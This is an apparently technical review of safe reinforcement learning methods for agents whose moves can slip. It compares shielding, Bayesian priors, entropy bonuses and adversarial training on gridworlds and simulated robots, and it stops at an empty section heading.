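This agent starts out assuming that moves never slip, which is normally a dangerous mistake. It is protected because it also assumes that its own later choices will be the worst possible. On a square next to lava, the worst choice is to walk in, so the agent at first treats any step onto such a square as certain to end in a violation. It therefore keeps at least one square between itself and the lava, and can learn about slips from there.

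The layout probably helped too, since there must have been a way across that avoided the squares next to unsafe ones. If the agent had taken even one step beside an unsafe square in each episode, with a 3% chance of slipping into it, the chance of 500 episodes without an accident would have been about one in four million.

The designers also tuned the method to this grid by setting the risk threshold (0.82) close to the probability that a move works (0.85), and the viewing distance close to the size of the gap at the bridge. The 0% failure rate therefore depends partly on information that the agent was supposed to lack. The designers advise more conservative settings when the environment is unknown.

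Padding didn't prevent every accident in Pac-Man, where the randomness comes from the ghosts. It reduced the failure rate from 52.69% to 10.77% over 20,000 episodes. (The paper also says that the agent without padding needed 80,000 episodes to win its first game, which doesn't fit a 47% success rate over 20,000.)

### Starting from a guess about slips

Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, let the designer give the agent a prior, which is an initial guess about slips expressed as imaginary past results for each action on each square. Each real move adds one to the count for the square where the agent landed, and the estimated probability of a result is its share of the total count. The total also measures how much evidence the agent has, so the agent can be more careful when it has little data.

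The agent calculates

Φ = r + √(V · C / (1 − C))

Here r is the expected risk of an action over the next two steps, assuming the safest choices after the first. V is the variance of the agent's estimate of that risk, and C is the required confidence. By Cantelli's inequality, a general bound on how far a quantity can rise above its average, the agent can have at least confidence C that the risk is no higher than Φ. This bound is approximate because r and V are approximations. The agent may take any action for which Φ is within a set limit. If no action qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest expected risk. C falls towards zero as the agent revisits a square, so eventually only r determines which actions are allowed.

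Mitta and colleagues compared three priors, again on a 20×20 bridge crossing, with a slip probability of 0.04. Each action has five possible results (the four directions and staying put), so each of the four wrong results has a probability of 1%. The last column shows how many tries without a slip into lava would bring the estimated chance of that slip down to 1%, leaving out the extra margin for uncertainty.

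| Prior | Starting counts (intended result, each other result) | Assumed chance of each wrong result | Tries to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 1, 1 | 20% | 95 |
| Too cautious | 12, 1 | 6.25% | 84 |
| Accurate | 96, 1 | 1% | 0 |

The results are averages over ten agents. In the remaining episodes, the agent ran out of time.

| Prior | Limit on Φ | Episodes | Crossed the bridge | Entered an unsafe square |
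|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 33% | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
| Uninformative | 1% | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| Too cautious | 33% | 500 | 424.3 | 32.1 |
| Too cautious | 1% | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
| Accurate | 1% | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| Accurate | 0.33% | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 |
| Q-learning with a penalty | none | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 |

With a 1% limit, the agents with the accurate prior had far more accidents than those with the cautious one. Mitta and colleagues explain that under the accurate prior, the estimated risk of a step beside an unsafe square is about 1%, so the agent soon allows it. Under the cautious prior, the estimate is 6.25%, so the agent stays further away. Records of where the agents went support this explanation. When the limit was tightened to 0.33%, the agents with the accurate prior were almost as safe as the cautious ones and still crossed more often than they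 did.

The 14.4 accidents amount to 2.9% of episodes, although the limit was 1%. The limit applies to each decision separately, so the risks can add up over an episode, as they can under Jansen and colleagues' δ-shield.

A strict limit made the agents with the uninformative prior more dangerous. They entered unsafe squares in 28% of episodes with the 1% limit and 11% with the 33% limit. Near a hazard, such an agent at first rates every action as too risky and can't tell which is safest, so it picks one at random. If nothing bad happens, that action looks safer than the others, and the agent repeats it on every later visit. In one case, the action was to stay put, so the agent remained on the same square until it slipped off.

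Caution can also prevent progress. When Mitta and colleagues added diagonal moves, the agents with the cautious prior and the 1% limit crossed the bridge only 17.6 times in 500 episodes. Raising the limit to 33% increased crossings to 444.7, but accidents also rose, from 14.5 to 38.9.

None of the three priors was too optimistic. If the starting counts were 996 for the intended result and 1 for each of the others, the agent would underestimate the probability of each wrong result by a factor of ten. With a limit of 0.33%, it would allow a step beside lava from early on. On average, it would fall in about four times in 400 tries before its estimate rose above the limit, and the same could happen at each new square.

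The experiments provide little evidence about how far ahead the agent should look. In a Pac-Man game, an agent that looked three steps ahead took 275 episodes to reach a 75% success rate and one that looked two steps ahead took 311, but each was run only once. Their failure rates were almost identical, at about 25%, because training stopped when the success rate passed 75%.

### Measuring every move in a simulator

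A designer with a simulator can collect the evidence before the agent takes its first real step. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the samples to build a robust MDP, in which the designer knows only a range for each transition probability and judges every policy by the worst values in those ranges. The equation for the minimum unavoidable risk then becomes

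β(s) = min_a max_P Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · β(s′)

for every safe state, where the maximum is over all probabilities inside the ranges that add up to 1. The agent picks the best action, and an imaginary adversary picks the worst probabilities. The shield gives the agent a risk budget, as the 2025 shield for known probabilities does, but calculates each step's risk with the adversary's values.

The ranges are Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard way to bound a probability from counts. Suppose an action leads to a particular result k times in N tries, and the designer accepts a probability τ that the interval misses the true value. The lower end is the τ/2 quantile of the beta distribution with parameters k and N − k + 1. The upper end is the 1 − τ/2 quantile of the one with parameters k + 1 and N − k. If the result never occurs, the lower end is zero and the upper end u satisfies

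(1 − u)^N = τ/2

In other words, u is the probability at which N tries would have a τ/2 chance of never producing that result. For a 95% interval, τ/2 is 0.025, and it takes 368 tries without that result to bring u below 1%.

The shield's intervals must all be correct at the same time. In a 9×9 grid with four moves and four possible results per move, there are 81 × 4 × 4 = 1,296 intervals. To keep the chance of any error within 5%, the designer can allow each interval a τ of only 0.05/1,296.

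| What must hold with 95% confidence | Intervals | Tries per action to bring u below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One interval | 1 | 368 |
| All intervals, with four known results per move | 1,296 | 1,081 |
| All intervals, if a move might lead to any square | 26,244 | 1,380 |

The number of tries per action grows only with the logarithm of the number of intervals. A larger grid therefore needs few extra tries for each action, but it has more actions to test. Even in the 9×9 grid, 1,081 tries for each of the 324 combinations of square and move add up to about 350,000 simulated moves.

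Ranges also make the shield more cautious about slips that do occur. At ε = 0.1, an agent that tried a step beside a bomb 1,081 times would hit the bomb about 36 times. The upper end of the interval would then be about 6%, so a robust shield with a 5% limit couldn't allow even one such step. The upper end would fall below 5% only after roughly 2,600 tries.

Most of these samples are needed because the slip probability is estimated separately for each square. A designer who knew that the whole grid was equally slippery could combine the results from every square and need far fewer samples.

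### Slips that never appear in the data

The upper end of the interval for an unseen result never reaches zero, however many tries the designer runs. In the 9×9 grid with known results, it would still be about 0.1% after 10,000 tries. If the designer doesn't know which squares a move can lead to, the adversary can use this small probability to send the agent from anywhere on the map straight into lava.

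Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe two ways around this problem. If the designer knows the graph of the environment, meaning which results each action can have, they need only estimate how likely those results are. Otherwise, the designer can assume that every possible result has at least a minimum probability p_min, much as Roderick and colleagues do in their method for exploring within closed sets.

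With this assumption, the designer adds up the lower ends of the intervals for every result seen so far. If the total exceeds 1 − p_min, there isn't enough probability left for another result. For example, suppose p_min is 1/30 and a move in the 9×9 grid always works. The lower end for the intended result passes 29/30 after 409 tries, and the designer can then conclude, at the chosen confidence level, that this move never slips.

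The test is much harder to pass when the move slips, because the lower end for each observed result is below its true probability and these shortfalls add up. With slips in all three other directions at ε = 0.1, it takes about 14,000 tries to rule out a fifth result. If the true probability of a rare slip is below p_min, the designer may wrongly rule it out.

### What the robust shield achieved

If all the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield allows stays within the risk limit from the first training episode onward. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the shield allows every policy that would meet the limit under the worst values in the intervals. Any further loss of reward comes from the width of the intervals, a loose estimate of β or the learning algorithm.

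The confidence level applies to training as a whole, while the risk limit applies to each episode. With 95% confidence and a 1% limit, there is up to a 5% chance that the samples were unrepresentative and the guarantee fails for all of training. Otherwise, the agent has at most a 1% chance of a violation in each episode.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared four shields. One used the true probabilities, and another used point estimates, which are the observed frequencies with no allowance for error. The other two were robust shields, one with a known graph and one with an assumed p_min. The team took between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state and tested two versions each of a media-streaming task, a colour-bomb grid and Pac-Man.

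In the 15×15 colour-bomb grid, a move works with probability 0.9, and otherwise the environment executes one of the other four actions. Moves never slip on "medic" squares. One version allows a 50% chance of hitting a bomb. In the other, the agent may hit bombs, but with at least 99% probability it must then reach a medic square within ten steps and be on one at the following step too. In the slippery version of Pac-Man, the agent's moves slip with the same probabilities. The limit on the chance of being caught is 50%, compared with 5% when the agent's moves always work.

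Shields built from point estimates often broke the limit with small to moderate samples, although they earned high rewards, particularly in Pac-Man. With 10 tries per action in the colour-bomb grid, any given slip has a 78% chance of never being observed. If the missed slip leads to a bomb, the shield treats the move as perfectly safe.

The robust shields stayed within the limit throughout but earned less reward. As the number of samples increased, the ranges narrowed and the rewards approached those of the shield with the true probabilities. In slippery Pac-Man, the smallest samples gave ranges so wide that no robust shield could meet even the 50% limit, so none could be tested.

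These tests are a weak check on safety. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report the results as graphs, averaged over three random seeds, with 15 episodes per evaluation. One violation in 15 episodes is 6.7%, so a single evaluation can't show whether an agent meets a 5% limit. The safety claim therefore rests mainly on the proof. The slippery tests with 50% limits also give little evidence of how much reward would remain under a strict limit.

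The proof in turn depends on the simulator. The designer must be able to place the agent in any state and try any action there, including next to a bomb. At 20,000 samples per action, this takes up to 22.5 million simulated moves in the colour-bomb grid. If the agent slips less often in the simulator than in the real environment, more samples only make the designer more confident in the wrong probabilities. The programs for these grids already contained the slip probability, so the designer could have read it from the code. Sampling would be more useful in a simulator where slips result from complicated physics.

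### Updating the shield during training

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that has no such simulator and must learn from its own training episodes. They assume the designer knows the graph but not the probabilities. The agent records where its moves lead, and every 1,000 episodes the program re-estimates the probabilities and builds a new shield.

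The shield allows an action if the agent could then keep its risk over the next 100 steps to at most 5%, even with the worst probabilities in the estimated ranges. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's. Like the δ-shield, it doesn't limit the risk over a whole episode.

At first, every action looks unsafe, and an agent that obeyed the shield might never collect the data to show otherwise. The agent therefore ignores the shield when it explores. With an exploration rate of 0.05 and four possible moves, an agent next to lava would choose to walk into it 1.25% of the time, even if the shield forbade it. When Brorholt and colleagues restricted exploration to allowed actions, agents in two of the five environments failed to find better routes.

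The agent's movement is partly random in all five environments, and in several of them slips are more likely near the hazard. In "antlion", the agent can slip towards a predator, and in "gravity", a gravity well can drag it in. Brorholt and colleagues ran each configuration 100 times. In most environments, agents with the adaptive shield committed about as many violations during training as agents with a shield that knew the true probabilities. Agents without a shield were generally less safe.

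This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that learning the probabilities is free of risk. If both shielded agents explored in the same way, exploration outside the shield may have caused many of both agents' violations and so hidden some of the difference between the shields.

Uncertainty about the slip probability reduced the agent's reward in the gravity environment. After training, the adaptive shield was about as safe as the one with the true probabilities, but the agent earned less than half the reward. The table also shows that this safety depended on the shield looking far enough ahead.

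| Shield in the gravity environment | Steps ahead | Reward | Unsafe episodes after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| True probabilities | 100 | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Adaptive | 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| Adaptive | 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| Adaptive | 100 | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Adaptive | 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

In another environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. It took the risky road, with a 40.1% chance of a violation, when it looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, and the safe road when it looked ahead 100 or more. An agent that looks only two steps ahead, as in the bridge-crossing experiments, would miss this kind of danger.

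The adaptive shield didn't always meet its 5% limit. In a task where an aircraft must avoid another plane, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. The other plane moves at random, so the agent needed more data than it did for fixed obstacles, and the shield mostly had to allow the least risky action available.

In this task, assuming the worst probabilities also made the agent favour familiar routes. The probability ranges were narrower for states it had visited often, so those states looked safer than ones it had hardly tried. The shield then kept the agent on an imperfect route even when a safer one might have existed. Mitta and colleagues' agent got stuck similarly, repeating the first harmless action it tried.

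Point estimates can make an agent too cautious as well as too bold. In the antlion environment, an agent whose shield used point estimates almost never left the area around its starting point. The formula in this experiment adds nine imaginary observations of each possible result. With four possible results, each estimate would start at 25%, and the estimate for a slip that never occurred would fall to 1% only after 864 tries. That probably explains why this agent stayed near the start, while the point estimates in the robust-shielding experiments led to accidents.

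More frequent updates had mixed effects. In the gravity environment, updating every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 reduced the violation probability after training from 3.9% to zero, but the reward fell from 8.27 to −2.32. In the aircraft task, more frequent updates raised the violation probability from 8.3% to 12.9%.

### What the designer must know in advance

All four methods reduce how much the designer has to know about slips, but each requires something else instead.

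| Method | Needed before the first real step | Source of data | Safety during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe padding | A starting assumption about moves, a view of nearby hazards, a suitable threshold | Training episodes | No fixed limit per episode |
| Bayesian exploration | A prior, a view of nearby hazards, a limit per decision | Training episodes | Approximate confidence for each decision |
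| Robust shielding | The unsafe states, the graph or p_min, a simulator | Simulator | Limit per episode, with a stated confidence |
| Adaptive shielding | The unsafe states and the graph | Training episodes | No fixed limit per episode |

Only robust shielding limits the probability of a violation over a whole episode from the start of training, and it does so by having the agent try dangerous moves in the simulator instead of the real environment. At ε = 0.1, collecting 1,081 samples of a single move beside lava in the real environment would cause about 36 falls. Agents that learn during training can avoid most of these falls by staying away from the edge, but their estimates then remain least certain where a slip would do the most harm.

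## Can a policy withstand more noise than it was trained with?

A noise shift is a difference between the action noise in training and the action noise in testing or use. For example, an agent that learned Cliff Walking at a slip probability of 0.5% walks along the cliff edge and falls in about 1.8% of episodes. If the slip probability rises to 5% and the agent keeps the same policy, it falls in about 17%. At that higher slip probability, an agent that walked one row further from the cliff would fall in about 2%, mostly because of the first step out of the start.

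The agent on the edge had learned the best policy for the noise in training, and its reward did not favor preparing for more. Retraining at 5% noise would move it back a row, but that wouldn't show whether a policy can withstand more noise than it was trained with, because the training and test noise would then be the same.

### A reward for keeping options open

One way to prepare an agent is to pay it for acting unpredictably. The entropy of a policy in state s measures how evenly it spreads its choices:

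H(s) = −Σ_a π(a | s) ln π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a. Entropy is zero if the agent always picks the same action, and it is highest, at ln n, if the agent picks evenly among n actions. Entropy-regularised learning adds this quantity to the reward at every step, so the agent maximizes the expected value of

Σ_t γ^t [r_t + T · H(s_t)]

where r_t is the ordinary reward, γ is the discount on later rewards and T, the temperature, sets how much the entropy is worth. Researchers mostly use this bonus to encourage exploration. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, studied its effect on the finished policy when some actions are unsafe.

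On open ground, where all four moves are safe, an agent can earn an entropy bonus of up to ln 4 (about 1.39) times the temperature. Beside a cliff only three moves are safe, so a policy that never steps off can earn at most ln 3 (about 1.10) times the temperature. The edge therefore has a slightly lower value, even for an agent that never slips. The row behind it also has a slightly lower value, because one of the four moves there leads to the edge.

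A strip of ground three rows deep above a long cliff shows the size of the effect. Suppose the agent can't step off the cliff, its only reward is the entropy bonus, and γ = 0.95. On the edge, the best policy moves up 46% of the time and to each side 27% of the time. In the middle row, it moves up 32% of the time and down only 16%, so the agent drifts away from the cliff even though it can't fall off.

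The bonus also changes how the agent values its next state. Q-learning uses only the value of the best next action. With the entropy bonus, the maximum becomes

T · ln Σ_a exp(Q(s, a) / T)

which counts every action, though it gives the good ones more weight. In the cliff example, the moves on an edge square were worth −6, −8, −8 and −113. If there were solid ground below, the last would be worth about −8 as well. Losing that fourth option lowers the value of the square by 0.10 at a temperature of 1 and by 0.97 at a temperature of 4.

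This resembles SARSA's caution, since in both cases the agent estimates the value of a policy that includes random moves. SARSA becomes less cautious as the exploration rate falls, and an entropy-regularised agent would too if the designer lowered the temperature during training. Massiani and colleagues advise against that common practice when robustness matters.

### What happened when the noise increased

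Massiani and colleagues first computed the best policies for a small grid with three cliff squares in the middle of the bottom row. As the temperature rose, the most likely path moved further from the cliff and took longer to reach the target. Moves never slip in this grid, so the experiment shows how far the agent stays from the cliff but not how it responds to noise.

The noise tests used two simulated machines and soft actor-critic (SAC), a neural-network learner with the entropy bonus built in. The first machine was a pendulum that starts upright and fails if it tips to 90 degrees. Its reward was highest at a lean of 40 degrees, which its motor is too weak to hold, so the agent had an incentive to lean as far as it could without falling. The second was Hopper, a one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and fails if it doesn't stay upright.

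The environments added no noise during training. In testing, the agent always took its most likely action, and the researchers added noise to each torque, drawn uniformly from a range around zero. They trained 25 agents at each temperature and ran each agent for 100 episodes at each noise level. The table gives the average share of episodes without a violation. "Half" means the noise could reach half the largest torque the agent can choose, and "full" means it could reach the largest torque.

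| Temperature | Pendulum, no noise | Pendulum, half | Pendulum, full | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, half | Hopper, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 42% | 100% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 61% | 89% | 83% | 48% |

In the pendulum experiments, all the agents look equally safe without noise, but those trained at higher temperatures withstand far more noise because they hold the pendulum closer to upright.

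The Hopper results are less reliable. At a temperature of 0.5 and half noise, the standard deviation between agents was 38 percentage points, so some agents rarely fell and others usually did. Robustness also didn't rise steadily with temperature, since agents trained at 0.4 did better at half noise (67%) than those trained at 0.5. Massiani and colleagues attribute the variation to training runs that settled on poor solutions.

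Some of the robust Hopper agents had also learned to stand still. The robot earns a small reward for staying upright, and it is hard to knock over when it isn't hopping. Standing still counts as a success in the table, which shows only whether the robot failed. Other agents hopped more slowly than those trained at low temperatures.

The comparison is between one temperature and another. It doesn't show whether the entropy bonus works better than simply adding noise during training.

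### Why the penalty must grow with the temperature

In the first version of the grid, a fence stops the agent from stepping off the cliff. In practice, designers usually have to discourage such steps with a penalty, and the entropy bonus weakens the penalty's effect. With the bonus, the best policy picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/T), where T is the temperature, so it never rules out any action. If stepping off the cliff is worth 10 points less than the best move, the agent is about 22,000 times less likely to choose it at a temperature of 1, but only about 12 times less likely at a temperature of 4.

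Massiani and colleagues show that the finite penalty of *Safe Value Functions* no longer makes every optimal policy safe once the agent earns the entropy bonus. A larger penalty can make the probability of each unsafe action arbitrarily small, but never zero. A finite penalty is enough to make the most likely action safe in every state from which safety is possible, so they deploy only that action. Their proofs assume that every move goes as intended.

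In the grid without the fence, a fallen agent stays in the cliff forever and still collects the bonus. All four moves lead back to the same place, so it can choose randomly at no loss. With γ = 0.95, the discounted bonuses add up to 27.7 times the temperature, so a high enough temperature makes them outweigh any fixed penalty. In the pendulum and Hopper tests, a failure ended the episode and cut off all later bonuses, which acted as an extra penalty that grew with the temperature.

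The bonus can also discourage the agent from finishing a task. If each step carries a penalty of 1 and four moves are available, the bonus for wandering randomly exceeds the penalty at any temperature above about 0.72. Massiani and colleagues avoid this in the grid by letting the agent keep collecting the bonus at the target.

The evidence linking entropy to safety under noise is still empirical. A higher temperature provably never reduces the total entropy the best safe policy collects, but there is not yet a proof that more entropy protects against action noise.

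### Training against an adversary

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, prepare the agent for noise by letting an adversary interfere with its actions. In the first of their two versions, the adversary takes over completely on some steps. If the agent's policy is π and the adversary's is π̄, the environment executes action a with probability

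(1 − α) · π(a | s) + α · π̄(a | s)

so α is the chance per step of a takeover. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return against the most harmful π̄. In the second version, which suits torques and other numerical actions, the adversary interferes on every step but only partly:

executed action = (1 − α) · a + α · ā

Here a is the agent's action and ā is the adversary's. If the action is a torque between −1 and 1 and α = 0.1, the blend can shift it by at most 0.2. Tessler and colleagues compare the takeover to a sudden push and the blend to a constant force, such as the extra weight of a robot that is heavier than expected.

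The adversary that takes over can produce uniform slips. If the agent intends "right" and the adversary picks each of the other three directions a third of the time, the slip probability is exactly ε = α. The adversary can produce any smaller ε by choosing the agent's intended action on some of its own turns. An agent's worst-case return is therefore a lower bound on its return under uniform slips with any ε up to α.

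The bound can be loose, because an adversary beside a cliff never wastes a turn on a harmless direction. Ten steps along the edge carry a 29% risk of a fall with uniform slips at ε = 0.1. An adversary with α = 0.1 always pushes down, which gives

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

| Ten steps, with the agent heading straight back after each downward slip | Uniform slips, ε = 0.1 | Adversary, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
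| On the edge | 29% | 65% |
| One row back | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Two rows back | 0.04% | 1.1% |

Against the adversary, the first row of clearance cuts the risk by a factor of about 7 and the second by about 9, compared with about 25 per row against uniform slips. An adversary with α = 0.1 is as dangerous as uniform slips at ε = 0.3 on the edge and at about ε = 0.27 one row back. An agent that meets a risk limit against this adversary on these walks would therefore also meet it with nearly three times as many random slips. This margin comes from the shape of the cliff, and there is no general guarantee for any ε above α.

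### How the agent learns the worst case

The value of a state under takeovers satisfies a simple equation, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, give for episodes of fixed length:

V(s) = (1 − α) · max_a Q(s, a) + α · min_b Q(s, b)

The agent gets the best action with probability 1 − α and the worst with probability α. The worst action is the same whatever the agent intended, so the risk of getting it on the current step doesn't affect the agent's choice. The risk on later steps does, but only by making dangerous states less valuable to enter.

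This is a weakness when slips depend on the intended direction, as they do in Frozen Lake. On the square with a hole on either side, the safest move under the default slips is to aim at one of the holes. An agent that learns from the equation above would never do that, because aiming at a hole is the worst action if the move goes as intended. An entropy-regularised agent that trains without slips has the same problem. Either method can still help by steering the agent away from such squares.

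Tessler and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy is optimal against takeovers. This isn't always true of the blend, where the adversary modifies every action and an agent may do better if it is unpredictable. Their neural-network method nevertheless uses deterministic policies for both versions, and they describe it as a heuristic.

The method extends DDPG, a standard learner for numerical actions, by training two networks, one for the agent and one for the adversary. The settings were chosen on Hopper, where values of α between 0.1 and 0.15 worked best for takeovers, and α = 0.1 was used on several other simulated robots. The tests varied the robots' mass and the probability that a random action replaced the agent's own. Both versions earned more reward than ordinary DDPG on most of the robots, often even without disturbances.

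The takeover version did worse than ordinary DDPG on one task, balancing a pole on a cart. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings chosen for Hopper may not have suited this task, or that an adversary with α = 0.1 was too strong for the agent to learn it. They report reward rather than violations in these 2019 experiments, so the results are only indirect evidence about safety.

In one of their additional tests, the agent acted without interference but still learned from the worst-case update. This matters for safe exploration because it would spare the agent many bad moves in training. The blended version kept most of its advantage, but the takeover version needed the adversary to actually interfere during training. An agent trained beside lava with that interference would fall in more often during training than one that faced only random slips at the same rate, so the training belongs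 in a simulator.

Liu and colleagues showed that learning the worst case doesn't have to take many more episodes than ordinary learning. Their algorithm keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of the value of every action. It takes the action with the highest optimistic value on most steps, and the one with the lowest pessimistic value with probability α. The gap between the two estimates limits how far the current policy can be from the best one. For S states, A actions, H steps per episode and a small permitted shortfall g in return, the number of episodes needed grows as

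S · A · H³ / g²

apart from logarithmic factors. This matches the best possible growth rate for ordinary learning without an adversary. The result concerns the quality of the policy and the reward lost along the way, and doesn't limit the number of accidents in training.

They tested the algorithm on Cliff Walking and on balancing a pole. The agent trained with α = 0.2 and then faced either random actions or a fixed adversary, which always moved it down in Cliff Walking. Averaged over 100 test runs, it generally earned much more reward than a similar algorithm trained without an adversary. The random actions could include the intended one, so a stated noise level of 0.2 in Cliff Walking would mean a slip probability of 0.15.

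### Choosing between equally good worst cases

A designer who knows only that the slip probability lies in some range can plan for the worst value in it. The robust shields that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build from simulator samples do this for risk. Several policies often perform equally well in the worst case, but some of them may be much better than others if conditions are less severe.

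Abate, Badings and colleagues propose a rule for breaking these ties in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025). One policy dominates another if it does at least as well for every set of probabilities in the range and better for at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy dominates it. They look for policies that are both best-effort and optimal in the worst case, and prove that at least one always exists when the uncertainty in each state is independent of the uncertainty in the others.

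The test uses a grid in which a slip leaves the agent where it is, and the aim is to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. For each direction the agent has two actions. The first slips with a fixed probability p, and the second with a probability between q and p. In the worst case the two are identical, so the agent never has a reason to choose the first. If p is 0.2 and q is 0, for instance, a route of ten moves takes 12.5 steps on average with the first action and between 10 and 12.5 with the second.

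PRISM, a popular program for analysing such models, has no rule that favours the second action. In a grid with 100 states, it chose the better action in 22%, 60% or 90% of states, depending on the order in which the researchers had listed the actions. When they ran the calculation again with the most favourable probabilities, considering only the policies that were optimal in the worst case, it chose the better action in every state. The second run increased the computing time from about 2 seconds to 4 for this grid, and by about a tenth for grids with 10,000 states. If policies are still tied, the researchers' full algorithm compares how quickly each one improves as conditions move away from the worst case.

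The grid contains no hazards, but the same rule could choose between two routes past lava with the same worst-case risk. The rule wouldn't help if the worst cases differed even slightly. An agent choosing between a route with a risk of exactly 9.9% and one with a risk anywhere between 0 and 10% would still take the first. Exact ties may also be rare when the ranges come from data, because each action then has a slightly different range. Abate and colleagues leave policies that are nearly optimal in the worst case to future work.

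### A planner that ignores the wind

Another approach gives the planner a separate estimate of danger because the planner's own model will be wrong. *C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) builds on Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and explores the promising ones further. The planner has to run quickly while the agent is acting, so its simulator may be crude. Before deployment, C-MCTS uses a slower, more accurate simulator to train a group of neural networks, the "safety critic", to predict how much harm will follow each action. The planner then drops any branch whose predicted harm exceeds the limit.

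Parthasarathy and colleagues tested this on an 8×8 grid with unsafe squares, where the agent must get from the bottom left to the top right. Along the top, wind pushes the agent down one square with probability 0.3, whatever action it chose. The planner's simulator left out the wind, but the critic learned from a simulator that included it. They report no safety violations with this arrangement.

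The result shows that a planner can be wrong about slips and still be safe if something else in the system is right about them, but not that the agent can withstand stronger wind than the critic was trained with. Parthasarathy and colleagues warn that a large mismatch between the critic's simulator and the real environment could affect the agent. In a different task, where a rover judges rocks with an unreliable sensor, they trained the critic in simulators that overstated the sensor's accuracy. The agent was less safe when the maximum error was 32.5% than when it was 11.7%.

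Their planner also ignores the critic and treats the action as allowed when the critic's networks disagree too much. In the rover task, a strict disagreement threshold caused it to ignore most of the warnings, and the agent exceeded its limit. This could be a particular problem after a noise shift, since extra slips may carry the agent to states that were rare in training, where the networks are more likely to disagree.

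### Is the worst case too cautious?

Abate and colleagues give the example of a drone flying in uncertain wind. The wind doesn't depend on the drone's policy, so a plan that assumes it will always blow in the most harmful direction may be too conservative.

In the six-square grid, the lowest achievable risk from the start is 7.3% with uniform slips at ε = 0.1 and 20.8% against an adversary with α = 0.1. A designer who planned for the adversary and set a 10% risk limit would conclude that no policy was safe enough, although the agent could do the task within that limit if its slips were random.

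The extra caution sometimes reduces return only slightly. In Cliff Walking, the best route under uniform slips at ε = 0.1 is one row back from the edge, but an agent that expects an adversary should take the top row. If the slips are random, the longer route lowers its return by roughly one point per episode and cuts its risk of falling during the ten steps above the cliff from 1.2% to 0.04%.

Whether the adversary is realistic depends on where the noise comes from. A sloping floor or a steady wind pushes in one direction, and an agent uphill of the lava faces the 65% risk in the table. In several grids from earlier experiments, slips are more likely near the hazard. The adversary covers both cases, provided that α is at least the highest slip probability anywhere in the grid.

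Worst-case planning can still exaggerate the danger of a steady wind. Suppose a path has lava on its left for ten squares and then on its right for the next ten, and wind pushes the agent sideways on one step in ten. If the wind keeps the same direction throughout, only half the path is dangerous and the risk is 65%. An adversary that chooses again on every square can make the wind change sides halfway, which raises the risk to 88%. The method of Abate and colleagues has the same limitation, because it requires the uncertainty in each state to be independent of the uncertainty in the others.

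Slips that come in runs cause the opposite error, making the "worst case" too optimistic even when it has the right overall slip rate and the most harmful direction. On a slope where every slip is downhill, suppose the agent slips with probability 0.1 on most steps and 0.5 immediately after another slip, which averages to one step in six. If it walks one row back from the edge, two consecutive slips send it over, and its risk over ten steps is about 40%. An adversary with α = 1/6 causes a fall only 25% of the time, because its takeovers are independent of one another.

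A designer who expected such runs could set α to 0.5 everywhere, but this might make even easy tasks look impossible. A better solution would be to record in the state whether the agent has just slipped, and to use a higher α when it has. Tessler and colleagues mention that α could vary with the state, though their experiments used a single value throughout.

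## How should a test of robustness to action noise be designed and read?

A claim that an agent is "robust to action noise" can mean that it learned its task in a noisy environment, that it copes with more noise than it was trained with, or that it had few accidents while learning. None of these implies the others. For example, an agent can fall many times in training and still learn a very safe policy, while one that never fell may do so as soon as the noise increases.

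The word "robustness" is also ambiguous about what stays the same when the noise changes. Massiani and colleagues point out that earlier work on the entropy bonus called a policy robust if it kept earning a high return, whereas they ask whether the agent still avoids failure. An agent can keep most of its return and still fall more often if each fall reduces the return only slightly.

### Training noise against test noise

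A table with a row for each training noise level and a column for each test noise level shows these results separately. The table below gives the chance of a fall per episode in Cliff Walking, with slips in all directions. Agents trained at 0 or 0.5% noise learn the route along the cliff edge, and those trained at 5% learn the route one row farther from the cliff.

| Slip probability in training | Tested at 0 | Tested at 0.5% | Tested at 5% |
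|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.8% | 17% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 1.8% | 17% |
| 5% | 0 | 0.17% | 2% |

Results on the diagonal, where the training and test noise levels match, show whether an agent can learn under that much noise. Results to the right of the diagonal show whether a trained policy still works under more noise than it was trained with. Results to the left show how much return an agent loses by being cautious when the noise is milder than in training. The agent trained at 5% loses return because it takes two extra steps even when nothing slips.

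The diagonal alone would hide the change of route, because the risk there rises only from 1.8% to 2% as the noise increases tenfold.

Falls during training need a separate column, with one count for each row, because they happen before the test begins.

During the test, the tester should freeze the policy and turn off exploration but leave the environment's action noise on. If the agent keeps learning at the new noise level, the result partly measures how fast it adapts.

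### SafeExplorer under noise

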